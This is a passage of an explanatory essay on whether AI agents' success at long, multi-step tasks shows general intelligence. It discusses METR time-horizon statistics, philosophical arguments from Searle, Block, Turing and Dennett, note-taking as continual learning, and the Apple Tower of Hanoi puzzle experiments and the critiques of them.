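Although the failure rate is constant within each task, the average success rate across tasks does not follow a single half-life, because hard tasks lower it at short lengths and easy tasks raise it at long lengths.

METR has direct evidence that tasks of similar length differ in this way. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every task had the same half-life of 137 minutes, GPT-5 should succeed in all six runs on at most about 6% of these tasks.

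Analysts disagree about how much this variation matters. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted a statistical model that gives each task its own difficulty, and concluded that METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar analysis had produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The results probably differ partly because Moss's measure of variation includes tasks whose human times METR had only estimated.

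Errors in the human times have a similar effect to real differences in difficulty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. When nobody had completed a task under timed conditions, staff guessed its length, and 80% of their guesses fall within a factor of four of the true value. A task listed at 25 minutes may actually take an hour, and an agent's failure on it then counts as a failure on a short task.

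Part of the gap comes from the way METR fits its curve. Until March 2026, a fitting error made every curve too shallow and generally lowered the 80% horizons. Occasional failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results to passes on every task under 15 minutes, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

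The choice of tasks also matters. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon on a larger set of tasks and raised it from 138 minutes to 214, with a confidence interval from 117 to 480. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) fitted curves to both sets without METR's mistake. On the earlier set, Zhao's curve for GPT-5 implies an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, close to the 39 that Ord's formula predicts from the same fit. On the larger set, it implies 42 minutes, but the formula predicts 78.

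The difference between 44 and 25 minutes is therefore weak evidence by itself. The wider pattern is stronger evidence, because in Zhao's curves for all ten leading models on the newer tasks, the 80% horizon is between about a tenth and a quarter of the 50% horizon.

### Does the failure rate change during a task?

Another possible cause of the gap is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve that allows the failure rate to rise or fall, and found a falling rate for every model. This persuaded Ord to change his mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) he accepted that the rate probably isn't constant. He also warned that Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but give estimates of the 99% horizon that differ by a factor of 20. Much useful work needs 99% reliability, and we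 can't tell from the data how long a task a model can do at that level.

Zhao objects that curves of this kind can't show what happens inside a task. In the invented example above, the failure rate seems to fall with length only because nearly all the successes at eight hours come from the easier half.

Repeated runs offer a way around this. Suppose an agent attempts each one-hour task twice and each two-hour task once, and a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the agent is as likely to succeed in both one-hour runs as in the single two-hour run. This holds however much the tasks differ in difficulty, provided that the mix of difficulty is the same at both lengths. If the failure rate falls as a run goes on, the agent should succeed in the two-hour run at least as often as it succeeds in both one-hour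 runs.

Zhao found no clear sign of a falling failure rate in any model. On the older tasks, GPT-5 was about as likely to succeed at two one-hour tasks as at one 72-minute task, which suggests that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on. The same pattern would appear if tasks became harder for AI faster than they became longer for people, and METR's data can't show which explanation is right. On the newer tasks, the result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks for which human completion times had been measured.

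A rising failure rate would bring the 80% and 50% horizons closer together within any one task. If Zhao is right about GPT-5, differences between tasks have to explain even more of the gap.

### Recovering from mistakes

Both pⁿ and the half-life formula treat the first mistake as final, but an agent that runs its program and sees an error message can fix the mistake. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps and repairs nine out of ten before they do any harm. Its effective step reliability is then 99.9%, the same as if it made a tenth as many mistakes and repaired none. It completes 100 steps 90% of the time instead of 37%.

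Ord found that a constant failure rate fit the data well, and took this as a sign that the agents of early 2025 were poor at recovering from mistakes. Kwa, West and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than older ones, which tended to repeat failed actions. Agents still struggled when the task gave no clear feedback. Without a failed test or an error message, an agent may miss a mistake and build later steps on it.

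People may be better than models at correcting their errors. In the data Ord used, people completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. If their failure rate were constant, they would complete about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Hamilton also found that the failure rate fell more steeply for people than for models, and suggested better error correction as the reason. Ord pointed out that mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern even if none of them corrected their errors.

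Finding a mistake can take more ability than doing the step that caused it. Anyone can copy a load figure into a spreadsheet, but it may take an experienced engineer to see that the figure is impossible for that kind of bridge. An agent that catches such errors during a long job has done something difficult, even if every step in its plan was routine.

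## Theory: does splitting work into easy steps count against intelligence?

Sceptics who use the easy-steps argument accept that an agent finished a long job but deny that this shows intelligence, so making the agent more reliable at each step does not answer them. The argument matters for AGI because agents often complete long jobs by decomposition, breaking a task into smaller ones that one worker can do in turn or several can share.

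Steps that are easy to carry out can be hard to choose, as in chess. Moving a piece takes no skill, but with about 30 legal moves at each turn, a player has roughly 10⁵⁹ possible sequences of 40 moves, and very few of them win against a strong opponent. So the easy-steps argument applies to chess only if someone else chose the moves.

### Right answers without understanding

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined being locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and the rules tell him which symbols to pass back, based only on their shapes. He doesn't know that the symbols coming in are stories and questions, or that the ones he returns are answers. Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a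 native speaker's. Yet he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

A common reply is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Similarly, a firm can build an aircraft although no single employee can. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This answer isn't decisive, because it assumes that nothing inside a person can understand what the person doesn't, which his opponents deny.

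Even if Searle is right, he gives no special reason to discount long work made of easy steps. He holds that no program is enough for understanding, so he would say the same of one that solved a hard problem in a single step. He does not object to machines as such, since he considers the brain a machine with causal powers that a program lacks. His conclusion is also about understanding, not performance, so if AGI means doing what people can do, the room's answers count in full.

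Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) comes closer to the sceptic's point. Block imagined programmers listing every possible typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one side always replies sensibly. A machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the person replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. The machine could talk sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it printed would be one that a programmer had already thought of.

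Tim Maudlin's look-up table is a machine of the same kind. Block assumed 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 sentences in an hour, so his own machine would have to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He argued that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible answers. The size does matter for LLMs, because no computer could store such a list. A model that copes with new conversations must therefore be doing something other than looking them up whole. It could still use stored fragments, and Block himself suggested a hybrid with a smaller list and a bag of tricks.

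*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, accepts that his machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows this. If so, observers could in principle judge an agent's intelligence by its behaviour, provided they tested it widely enough.

In another of Block's examples, which doesn't require an impossible machine, a man called Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with white against one and black against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so his play looks brilliant although every step is trivial. He gets no credit because the moves are the grandmasters', not because the steps are trivial. But if engineers give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, Block argued, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as a person's is, even though parents helped to produce it.

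### Simple steps in calculation and in the brain

Alan Turing's 1936 paper, reprinted in *Turing and Post on Computability* (Epstein and Carnielli, 1989), analyses what a person does when calculating by fixed rules. Turing's "computer" is a human clerk who writes symbols in squares, as in a child's arithmetic book. The clerk can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance and has a limited number of states of mind. Turing splits the work into steps that each change at most one symbol or shift the clerk's attention to a nearby square. The symbols in view and the clerk's state of mind determine the next step. Even reading a long number can take several steps, since nobody can tell fifteen nines in a row from sixteen without counting.

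Turing then replaced the state of mind with a written note. Suppose the clerk does one step, leaves, and forgets the work before coming back. The clerk must leave a note that explains how to do the next step and how to write the next note. The note and the symbols already written fully describe the state of the calculation, so a different clerk could take over after every step.

This analysis helps both sides. It shows that work which looks thoughtful can consist entirely of steps that need no thought. But it doesn't explain how the rules are found. A clerk can follow a method for finding the digits of π that a mathematician had to discover, and the sceptic can say that an agent working through someone else's plan resembles the clerk.

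The philosopher Daniel Dennett applied the same kind of analysis to minds. In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) quotes his 1978 account of how a programmer might design a system to understand questions in English. The programmer first divides the job among parts that remember, evaluate or supervise, as if each were a little person. The programmer then divides each part into several less clever ones, until the remaining parts only have to pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do. Any explanation of intelligence has to end with parts that are not intelligent, because otherwise it would assume what it is meant to explain.

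Dennett later regretted calling the parts a committee because he thought it suggested an orderly bureaucracy, whereas brain cells compete for energy and influence. Gesell and De Brigard (2018) argue that on his revised view, breaking a person down into ever simpler functions may not give the same hierarchy as building up from neurons. Both points concern which simple parts make up a mind and how they interact. Dennett still held that a machine could replace any single neuron.

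If working by easy steps rules out intelligence, then people aren't intelligent either. The same rule would exclude much expert work. An accountant audits a company one entry at a time, and an airline carries thousands of passengers a day although no employee could run it alone. Block accepted that human thinking is much more mechanical than some people like to believe, and objected to only one kind of mechanism. The sceptic needs a similarly narrow objection, for example that the agent, like Jones, borrowed its steps.

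### Who chose the steps?

Experimenters sometimes deliberately supply the plan. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separated planning from execution to measure execution alone. In the million-step puzzle run, the technology company Cognizant (2025) gave each agent a single decision to make. Success in these tests is good evidence that a model can carry out steps accurately, but almost no evidence that it can plan them.

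On other tasks, planning is a large part of the work. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* contrasts writing a simple function, which takes five minutes and little planning, with getting the best score in a machine-learning experiment over eight hours. In the longer task, the agent has to decide how to use its remaining time and computing power. Models often misjudge how long their work will take, or stick with a failing approach. An agent that managed its eight hours well, without instructions, would show an ability that none of its individual commands required.

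Scaffolds make it harder to tell how much of a result to credit to the model. *Harness design for long-running application development*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, reports that better prompts and scaffolds raised Claude's performance well above its starting level in both visual design and coding, until progress in both levelled off. The engineers deserve credit for that gain, but their share can shrink as models improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could read, so engineers set up the scaffold to clear that text and start afresh. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cites this fix as an example of how a scaffold's assumptions about a model's weaknesses can go out of date, as they did with Claude Opus 4.5. Engineers can find out how much a model still depends on its scaffold by removing one part at a time and repeating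 the task.

The plan may also come from the training data. An agent that sets up an online shop was probably trained on hundreds of guides to doing so. People learn plans from books too, and we don't think less of an engineer for using a standard bridge design, but we expect the engineer to notice when that design won't suit the site. A tester can look for the same ability in an agent by changing a familiar task so that the usual plan fails.

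How much it matters that people wrote the plan depends partly on the definition of AGI. Under the economic definition, a plan that engineers write once and agents reuse on ten thousand jobs takes almost no human work per job, so it barely weakens the claim that the agents are AGI. If a manager has to write a new plan for every job, the AI hasn't taken over that work. Under the definition based on efficient learning, even the reusable plan counts against the agent, because the agent didn't work it out for itself.

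### Could a newcomer take over?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has suggested sorting long tasks by whether a newcomer could easily take them over. Suppose Alice is partway through a task when her employer replaces her with Bob, who is clever but has no background in it. If Bob can carry on smoothly after a short talk with Alice or a look at her notes, the task is "tag-team-able". Byrnes thinks future models will probably manage long tasks of this sort, but he doesn't think that would be enough for AI to transform the world.

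Other tasks depend on what Alice has learned while doing them. After a year of building a software system, she knows why the team abandoned its first design, which customer relies on an odd feature, and which two modules fail if anyone changes just one of them. None of this is on the internet, so a model can't have learned it in training. It has to get these facts from its context window, the text it can read at one time. Byrnes expects models to struggle more as such facts multiply and depend on one another. In his view, this explains why models could do very well in self-contained programming contests and less well on large, peculiar codebases. People take in such details more slowly than models at first, but they keep learning for months.

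In Byrnes's test, a newcomer fails to take over a task when the next step requires more background than anyone can pass on quickly. This isn't simply a matter of how far steps depend on one another. In Turing's calculation every step depends on the one before, yet any clerk can take over because the note is short and complete. The test is therefore a useful addition to task length. Halfway through a month of processing standard insurance claims, a newcomer could take over, but not halfway through a month of redesigning the claims system.

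One reader replied to Byrnes that a task may be suitable for a relay even if it doesn't look that way to the person doing it. Alice has to decide which facts Bob will need, and she may have to understand the whole task to choose well.

### Can notes replace experience?

Engineers already run long projects by having AI agents work in turns. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* compares the problem to a software team working in shifts, where each engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift. Its solution is to have one agent set up the project and later agents each make some progress and leave clear records for the next. Anthropic's *Long-running Claude* recommends a progress file that also lists failed approaches, so that later sessions don't try them again. A sample entry lists an equation-solving method that didn't suit the problem and the method that replaced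 it. Alice's memory of the abandoned design is this kind of knowledge, and a sentence or two may be enough to pass it on.

Byrnes doubts that notes can pass on deeper understanding. In the discussion of his post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he asks readers to imagine an LLM whose training data contain no linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. Someone puts several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asks hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the LLM would fail, though nobody had run the experiment.

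Byrnes's reason is that a model's weights, the internal numbers set in training, don't change while it works. To produce each word, the model passes the text through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the ones before. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and Byrnes thinks a model has too few layers to build up so many new ideas. Writing notes wouldn't help, because the notes are more text that the model has to interpret from scratch for every word. A human student would spend weeks with the same books, and her brain would change as she learned. If she could send her notes back to her earlier self, she would still need weeks of study to understand them.

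Another participant replied that writing gets around the limit on layers, because the last layer's results can go into the next words, which then become input to the first layer. A model that had written a good explanation of matrices could quickly grasp the idea from its own text and use the remaining layers for the next idea. Training could reward models for writing explanations that suit them and for noticing when an explanation hasn't worked. The participant conceded that models at the time were bad at this and that such training might be very inefficient. But many jobs, perhaps including most AI research, may not need anything as new as linear algebra would be to that model.

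Byrnes accepts that an LLM could in principle do anything by following written instructions one at a time, like Turing's clerk, without understanding them, but he thinks this is an unrealistic way to do new mathematics. The disagreement is therefore about how much a real model can do with a practical quantity of notes, and experiments could help settle it.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) argues that notes will be enough for most practical purposes. After each task, the model would write a few short reminders that stay in its context window and longer documentation that it can look up. In the essay's example, which uses invented figures, a model has room for a million tokens (words or pieces of words) and needs half for the task at hand. If it does ten tasks a day and keeps 1,000 tokens of reminders from each, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then the developer may have released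 a better model, which would inherit the reminders and shorten them.

The essay concedes that this worked only moderately well when the essay was published, because models weren't good at writing or using notes. To write a useful note, a model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy of itself wouldn't. A related difficulty, according to Anthropic, is that an agent must choose what to remember before it knows what it will do next. A larger context window helps only up to a point. The software engineer Addy Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that even a million-token window fills up, and that performance declines well before then. The essay also distinguishes having the right information from being more capable, and predicts that most gains in capability will come from new models. On that view, Bob could learn everything Alice had found out by reading notes and still not be as good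 an engineer as she is.

Developers may eventually let models update their weights while they work, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that this may be closer than people assume. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is some evidence that continual learning is an easier problem than it seems. If models could learn this way, Byrnes's objection would apply to LLMs as they are usually run today, but not to every system built on them.

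Good notes also complicate the sceptic's case. Suppose twenty agents, working in turn, complete a design that a newcomer normally couldn't take over, each relying on notes from earlier stages. Each agent's part may be easy given the notes, but somebody had to see what mattered and explain it. If the agents wrote the notes themselves, that is evidence of understanding, but if an engineer wrote them, much of the understanding was the engineer's.

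### Checking the parts and fitting them together

According to *Long-running Claude*, long scientific projects without supervision depend on the agent having some way to check its results. Whoever writes a check needs to know what a right answer looks like, so a thorough set of tests supplies part of the competence the project requires. In large code rewrites, for example, the agent can check the new program against the old one. An agent that has to invent its own tests, or decide what would count as success, does more of the work itself.

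Parts that pass their own checks may still not fit together. If two teams building a bridge measure height from different sea levels, each half can pass inspection and still not meet the other. Neither team can notice the mismatch by looking only at its own half, so someone has to consider both. A common standard can remove that need. A kettle maker has to know the voltage and the shape of the plug, but nothing about the power station. However, whoever wrote the standard had to understand both sides, so the understanding may have come from someone else, years before the work.

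### An encyclopedia and a company

Writing an encyclopedia and founding a company both take many steps, most of them ordinary. They differ in how much of the work depends on choosing those steps and understanding how they affect one another.

| | Writing an encyclopedia | Founding a company |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the steps? | Editors can adapt the list of entries and the house style of an earlier encyclopedia | The founder decides what to sell and often has to change the plan |
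| Could a newcomer take over? | Yes, for most articles | Only after weeks or months of getting to know the product, staff and customers |
| Can someone check each result? | Usually, against published sources | Often not for months, and poor sales may have several causes |
| Do the parts fit without anyone understanding the whole? | Mostly, though related articles must agree | Rarely, because price, product, hiring and funding affect one another |

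Language models have already written an encyclopedia, LLMpedia. Its article on Turing's 1936 paper lists King's College London among the institutions whose advances formed the paper's mathematical background. Turing was a fellow of King's College, Cambridge, so the model may well have confused the two. A reader with a biography of Turing could check this in a few minutes without opening any other article.

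Suppose agents wrote 100,000 good articles, each of which would have taken a person half a day. One person would need about 200 years of full-time work to write them all. This would show great stamina and wide knowledge, but it would be weak evidence of planning if people had supplied the list of entries, the style guide and the checks. The evidence would be stronger if the agents had decided how to divide up human knowledge and had noticed when two articles contradicted each other about the same war.

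A founder might build a profitable company in only two years, with a hundredth of the labour. An agent that did this would provide better evidence of ability if it found the opening in the market, changed the product when customers turned it down, and worked out why sales had improved. That would be true even if each email, form and phone call was easy. The evidence would be much weaker if a human founder made those decisions and the agent only registered the company and ran the payroll.

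An agent can start a company without doing much of the planning, because some companies come with a plan. Someone who opens another branch of a sandwich chain is starting a business, but the chain's manual covers the menu, suppliers and shop layout. An agent that opened a successful branch would have done useful work, but most of the credit for the plan would belong to the people who wrote the manual.

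## Controlled experiments: puzzles made longer step by step

To find out whether length alone makes models fail, researchers need a task that they can lengthen without changing its rules. In June 2025, Apple researchers did this with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They made the puzzles larger step by step, and every model they tested eventually reached a size at which its accuracy fell to about zero. The Decoder reported that sceptics took this as confirmation that LLMs don't really reason. Critics of the paper replied that the experiment had measured something else.

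### Four puzzles and a collapse

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, all the others have to go to the spare peg, and afterwards they have to move back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one. With N disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

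| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Size at which accuracy was near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of N disks | 2ᴺ − 1 moves | 8 or 9 disks |
| Checker jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents over a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for three pairs | 3 pairs, for most models |
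| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks from two stacks into one stack in a given order | Roughly proportional to N | 30 blocks |

The team compared reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, with versions of the same models that don't. The main pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Each model attempted each size of puzzle 25 times. A simulator checked every move, and an attempt failed if it contained one illegal move. Solutions didn't have to be the shortest possible.

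On the smallest puzzles, the models without written working did about as well as the reasoning models or better, and used less text. Reasoning models did better at medium sizes, but beyond a certain size both kinds failed almost every time. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less working, although they were well below their length limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

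For Hanoi and checker jumping, the researchers also included a solution method in the prompt, but the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. This surprised the researchers because finding a method should take far more work than following one. For Hanoi, they think the training data likely contain the standard solution. If the models had already learned it, including it in the prompt would add nothing, and the failures must have come from carrying it out.

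The method supplied for checker jumping was a search, which tries each possible move in turn and goes back when it gets stuck. A model that followed it still had to do nearly all the work of finding the solution, so that half of the experiment doesn't test whether models can follow a known sequence of steps.

### Steady slips or a sudden loss of ability?

Part of the collapse may come from how quickly Hanoi solutions lengthen. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and almost none with nine. The ninth disk lengthens the solution from 255 moves to 511. If every move carries the same small risk of error, doubling the length squares the chance of success, which would fall from 18% to about 3%, or less than one success in 25 attempts. A model that made one wrong move in every 150 would show about this drop, even with the same error rate per move at nine disks as at eight.

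A constant risk of error on each move doesn't explain all the results, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks, yet made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve. If the risk were constant, the first mistake would tend to come at about the same point in both puzzles. The models may have made mistakes sooner on the larger puzzles because they reasoned less.

Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random errors by setting R1's temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most probable next token. R1 still collapsed, at eight disks. This shows that random choice isn't the main cause, but a model's most probable token can also be wrong, so mistakes can still accumulate at zero temperature.

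Slips alone can't explain the failures on river crossing. Most models failed the three-pair version, which takes only 11 moves, and Claude typically went wrong around the fourth move. For slips to cut success below 5%, a model would have to get nearly a quarter of its moves wrong. At least some of those moves must have been hard for it, although it solved the 31-move version of Hanoi almost every time.

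### Why a short puzzle can be harder

The most widely shared reply to Apple came within days. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that Apple's team had measured complexity by the minimum number of moves, and so had confused carrying out a solution with finding one. Claude Opus wrote most of the reply, and Lawsen later said it was a joke filled with errors, according to The Decoder. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed it as an "error-ridden joke". Some of its points are still right, so each is worth checking.

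The point about move counts is sound. In Hanoi, at most three moves are legal in any position, and a simple rule determines the right one, so a player who knows the rule never has to search. Blocks World takes far fewer moves, but the number of options at each move grows with the number of blocks. Finding the shortest solution is also NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large case. Lawsen quotes a prompt that asked for the shortest solution, although the simulator accepted any valid one. The prompt in Apple's revised paper doesn't ask for the shortest solution.

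River crossing also requires choices. With three pairs and a boat for two, there are nine legal ways to fill the boat for the first crossing, and the solver has to look ahead to see which of them can lead to a solution.

Shojaee and colleagues accept that river crossing generally offers more choices per move than Hanoi, but they answer that, at the sizes they tested, the 11-move river-crossing solution has a vastly smaller search space than the 255-move Hanoi solution. This difference would matter if the models solved Hanoi by searching, but a model that knows the rule doesn't need to search. Their own explanation is that larger river-crossing puzzles are probably rare on the web, so models had little chance to learn them. The two explanations are compatible, because a solver who hasn't learned a method has to search.

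Later work also separates length from other demands. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) treats three properties of a puzzle as limits on what a model can learn about it: the growth of the solution, the number of possible actions, and how local the effect of each move is. Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, point out that a long string of one repeated letter is trivial to process, while a short logic puzzle may need many steps of inference.

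Samiei and colleagues still consider longer solutions the right test of reasoning. A model that has learned the method should be able to extend it to problems that need longer solutions, while one that has only memorised short solutions will fail. This is probably the best defence of the longer-puzzle argument. But they say people can do long calculations reliably "given sufficient attention and working memory", and a fair comparison must give models something similar, such as room to write and a way to check their work.

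### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen also argued that solutions to the largest Hanoi puzzles didn't fit within the models' token limits. At about ten tokens a move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, which is more than the 64,000 available to Claude and DeepSeek. The original analysis had also considered a much lower limit of six or seven disks, which would have neatly explained the collapse, but that limit assumed that a model rewrites the whole list of moves at every step, which models don't do in practice.

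The corrected version says that most models failed well before they reached their output limit. It suggests that they cut their answers short, and cites a reply in which a model wrote that "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This probably explains some failures on very large puzzles. But stopping early would leave an incomplete list of correct moves, and Apple's simulator found wrong moves near the beginning. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50, and with ten disks it came around move 100. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks, and the collapse at eight or nine disks remained.

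Lawsen was right that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that, for a boat that holds k people, a solution exists only if k is at least 4 or the number of pairs is at most 2k − 1. A three-person boat therefore works for at most five pairs. Apple's team had used that boat for six or more pairs and counted every attempt as a failure. The revised paper leaves those puzzles out, which doesn't change the main result because most models had already failed with three pairs.

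### Does writing a program count?

Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote one with very high accuracy, using under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials to give precise rates. Writing out the moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens.

Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, similarly argued in a critique summarised by The Decoder that a model that can write the program and explain the method understands the puzzle, even if it can't list 32,767 moves. Chan also thought the models showed good judgement in doing less working, because it is sensible to look for an alternative when the manual solution is thousands of moves long and a mistake is likely.

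Chan objects more broadly to the idea that a system either reasons or merely memorises. People catch a ball with learned rules of thumb, not by solving equations, and models also rely on shortcuts that carry over to some new problems but not others. A failure on a toy puzzle therefore reveals little about a model's general ability unless the same weakness appears in real tasks. Chan also asks why a debate about AGI should consider the model alone when it normally comes with tools. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) calls the collapse an "agentic gap" and also attributes it to features of the experiment.

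Shojaee and colleagues reply that tools would hide what they wanted to measure. A teacher who asks a student to solve an integral by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. This is a good reason to ban programs in a study of how models work through steps, but a weaker one in an argument about AGI, because a capable office worker with 1,023 repetitive moves to make would also look for a way to automate them.

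The program isn't strong evidence of reasoning either, since a model could have memorized it. A better test would be whether the model adapts the program when the rules change, for example when moves between two of the pegs are forbidden.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha and colleagues suspected that the models Apple tested knew the right plan but failed to carry it out, because they made many correct moves before going wrong. To measure execution by itself, they designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the experimenter names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "chair" is 12 and "river" is −30, the total goes from 0 to 12 and then to −18.

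They began with seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out any working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have done so 86% of the time.

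Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although they had no advantage in knowledge and were barely better on the first turn. A test of single additions would have missed the difference. The experiment supports Sinha and colleagues' reading of the Hanoi results, because it shows that models can fail a long task even when they have the plan and can do each step. It can't explain the river-crossing failures, which came too early for length to be the cause.

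### How a model's own mistakes affect it

The models also became less accurate as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn on whether the new total followed from the previous one, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later turns wrong. The decline could have come from the growing amount of text or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, they rewrote the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100.

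The smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the record contained no mistakes, so the amount of text matters. Their accuracy fell further as the share of mistakes rose. Much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a clean record, but they too got worse when it contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since the likely continuation of a series of wrong sums is another wrong sum. People, by contrast, usually get better at a task as they repeat it.

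Qwen3's reasoning versions didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded correct answers, or because the software removed the working from earlier turns, so the models approached each turn afresh. Deleting older turns also helped a model that didn't write out its working. Telling models to check their previous total was less useful, because the checks took up space and introduced new mistakes.

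Something similar may happen in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that earlier errors had led to repeated mistakes in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These figures depend on the researchers' judgement, so they are weaker evidence than the experiment.

### With and without written steps

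Writing out their working made a much larger difference when models had to do many steps in one reply. For this test, Sinha and colleagues gave each model a whole list of words at once and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Written working | Longest list |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 6 words at most |
| Kimi K2 | No | 6 words at most |
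| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | More than 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 120 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 384 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 432 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 2,176 |

Because a model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, writing down each subtotal and reading it back helps. In theory, a model could learn to add a list all at once, so the researchers repeated the test with multiplying chains of 2 × 2 matrices, for which computer scientists generally think no such shortcut exists. The models could multiply many matrices when they wrote out the steps, but none could multiply even two without doing so.

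These results matter for comparisons with people, since someone asked to add 100 numbers without a pen would probably fail too. The restriction is still useful for measuring how much a model can do in a single pass, which was a handful of additions for models of 2025.

The gap between the reasoning models is smaller than it looks in the table. If every step carries the same risk of error, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 2,000, so both would look perfect on a short test. Developers have released much stronger models since the study appeared in September 2025, so the 2,176-step result doesn't show the limit of current models.

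### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* described a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it in place. The model replied with its move and the new position, and the software passed both to the next call.

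With this strategy, the model has less to keep track of than with the one in Apple's prompt. Apple supplied a recursive method, which solves the puzzle by solving smaller versions of it inside one another, so the model has to track its progress in each one. With Cognizant's strategy, the model needs to know only the last move and the current position of the disks.

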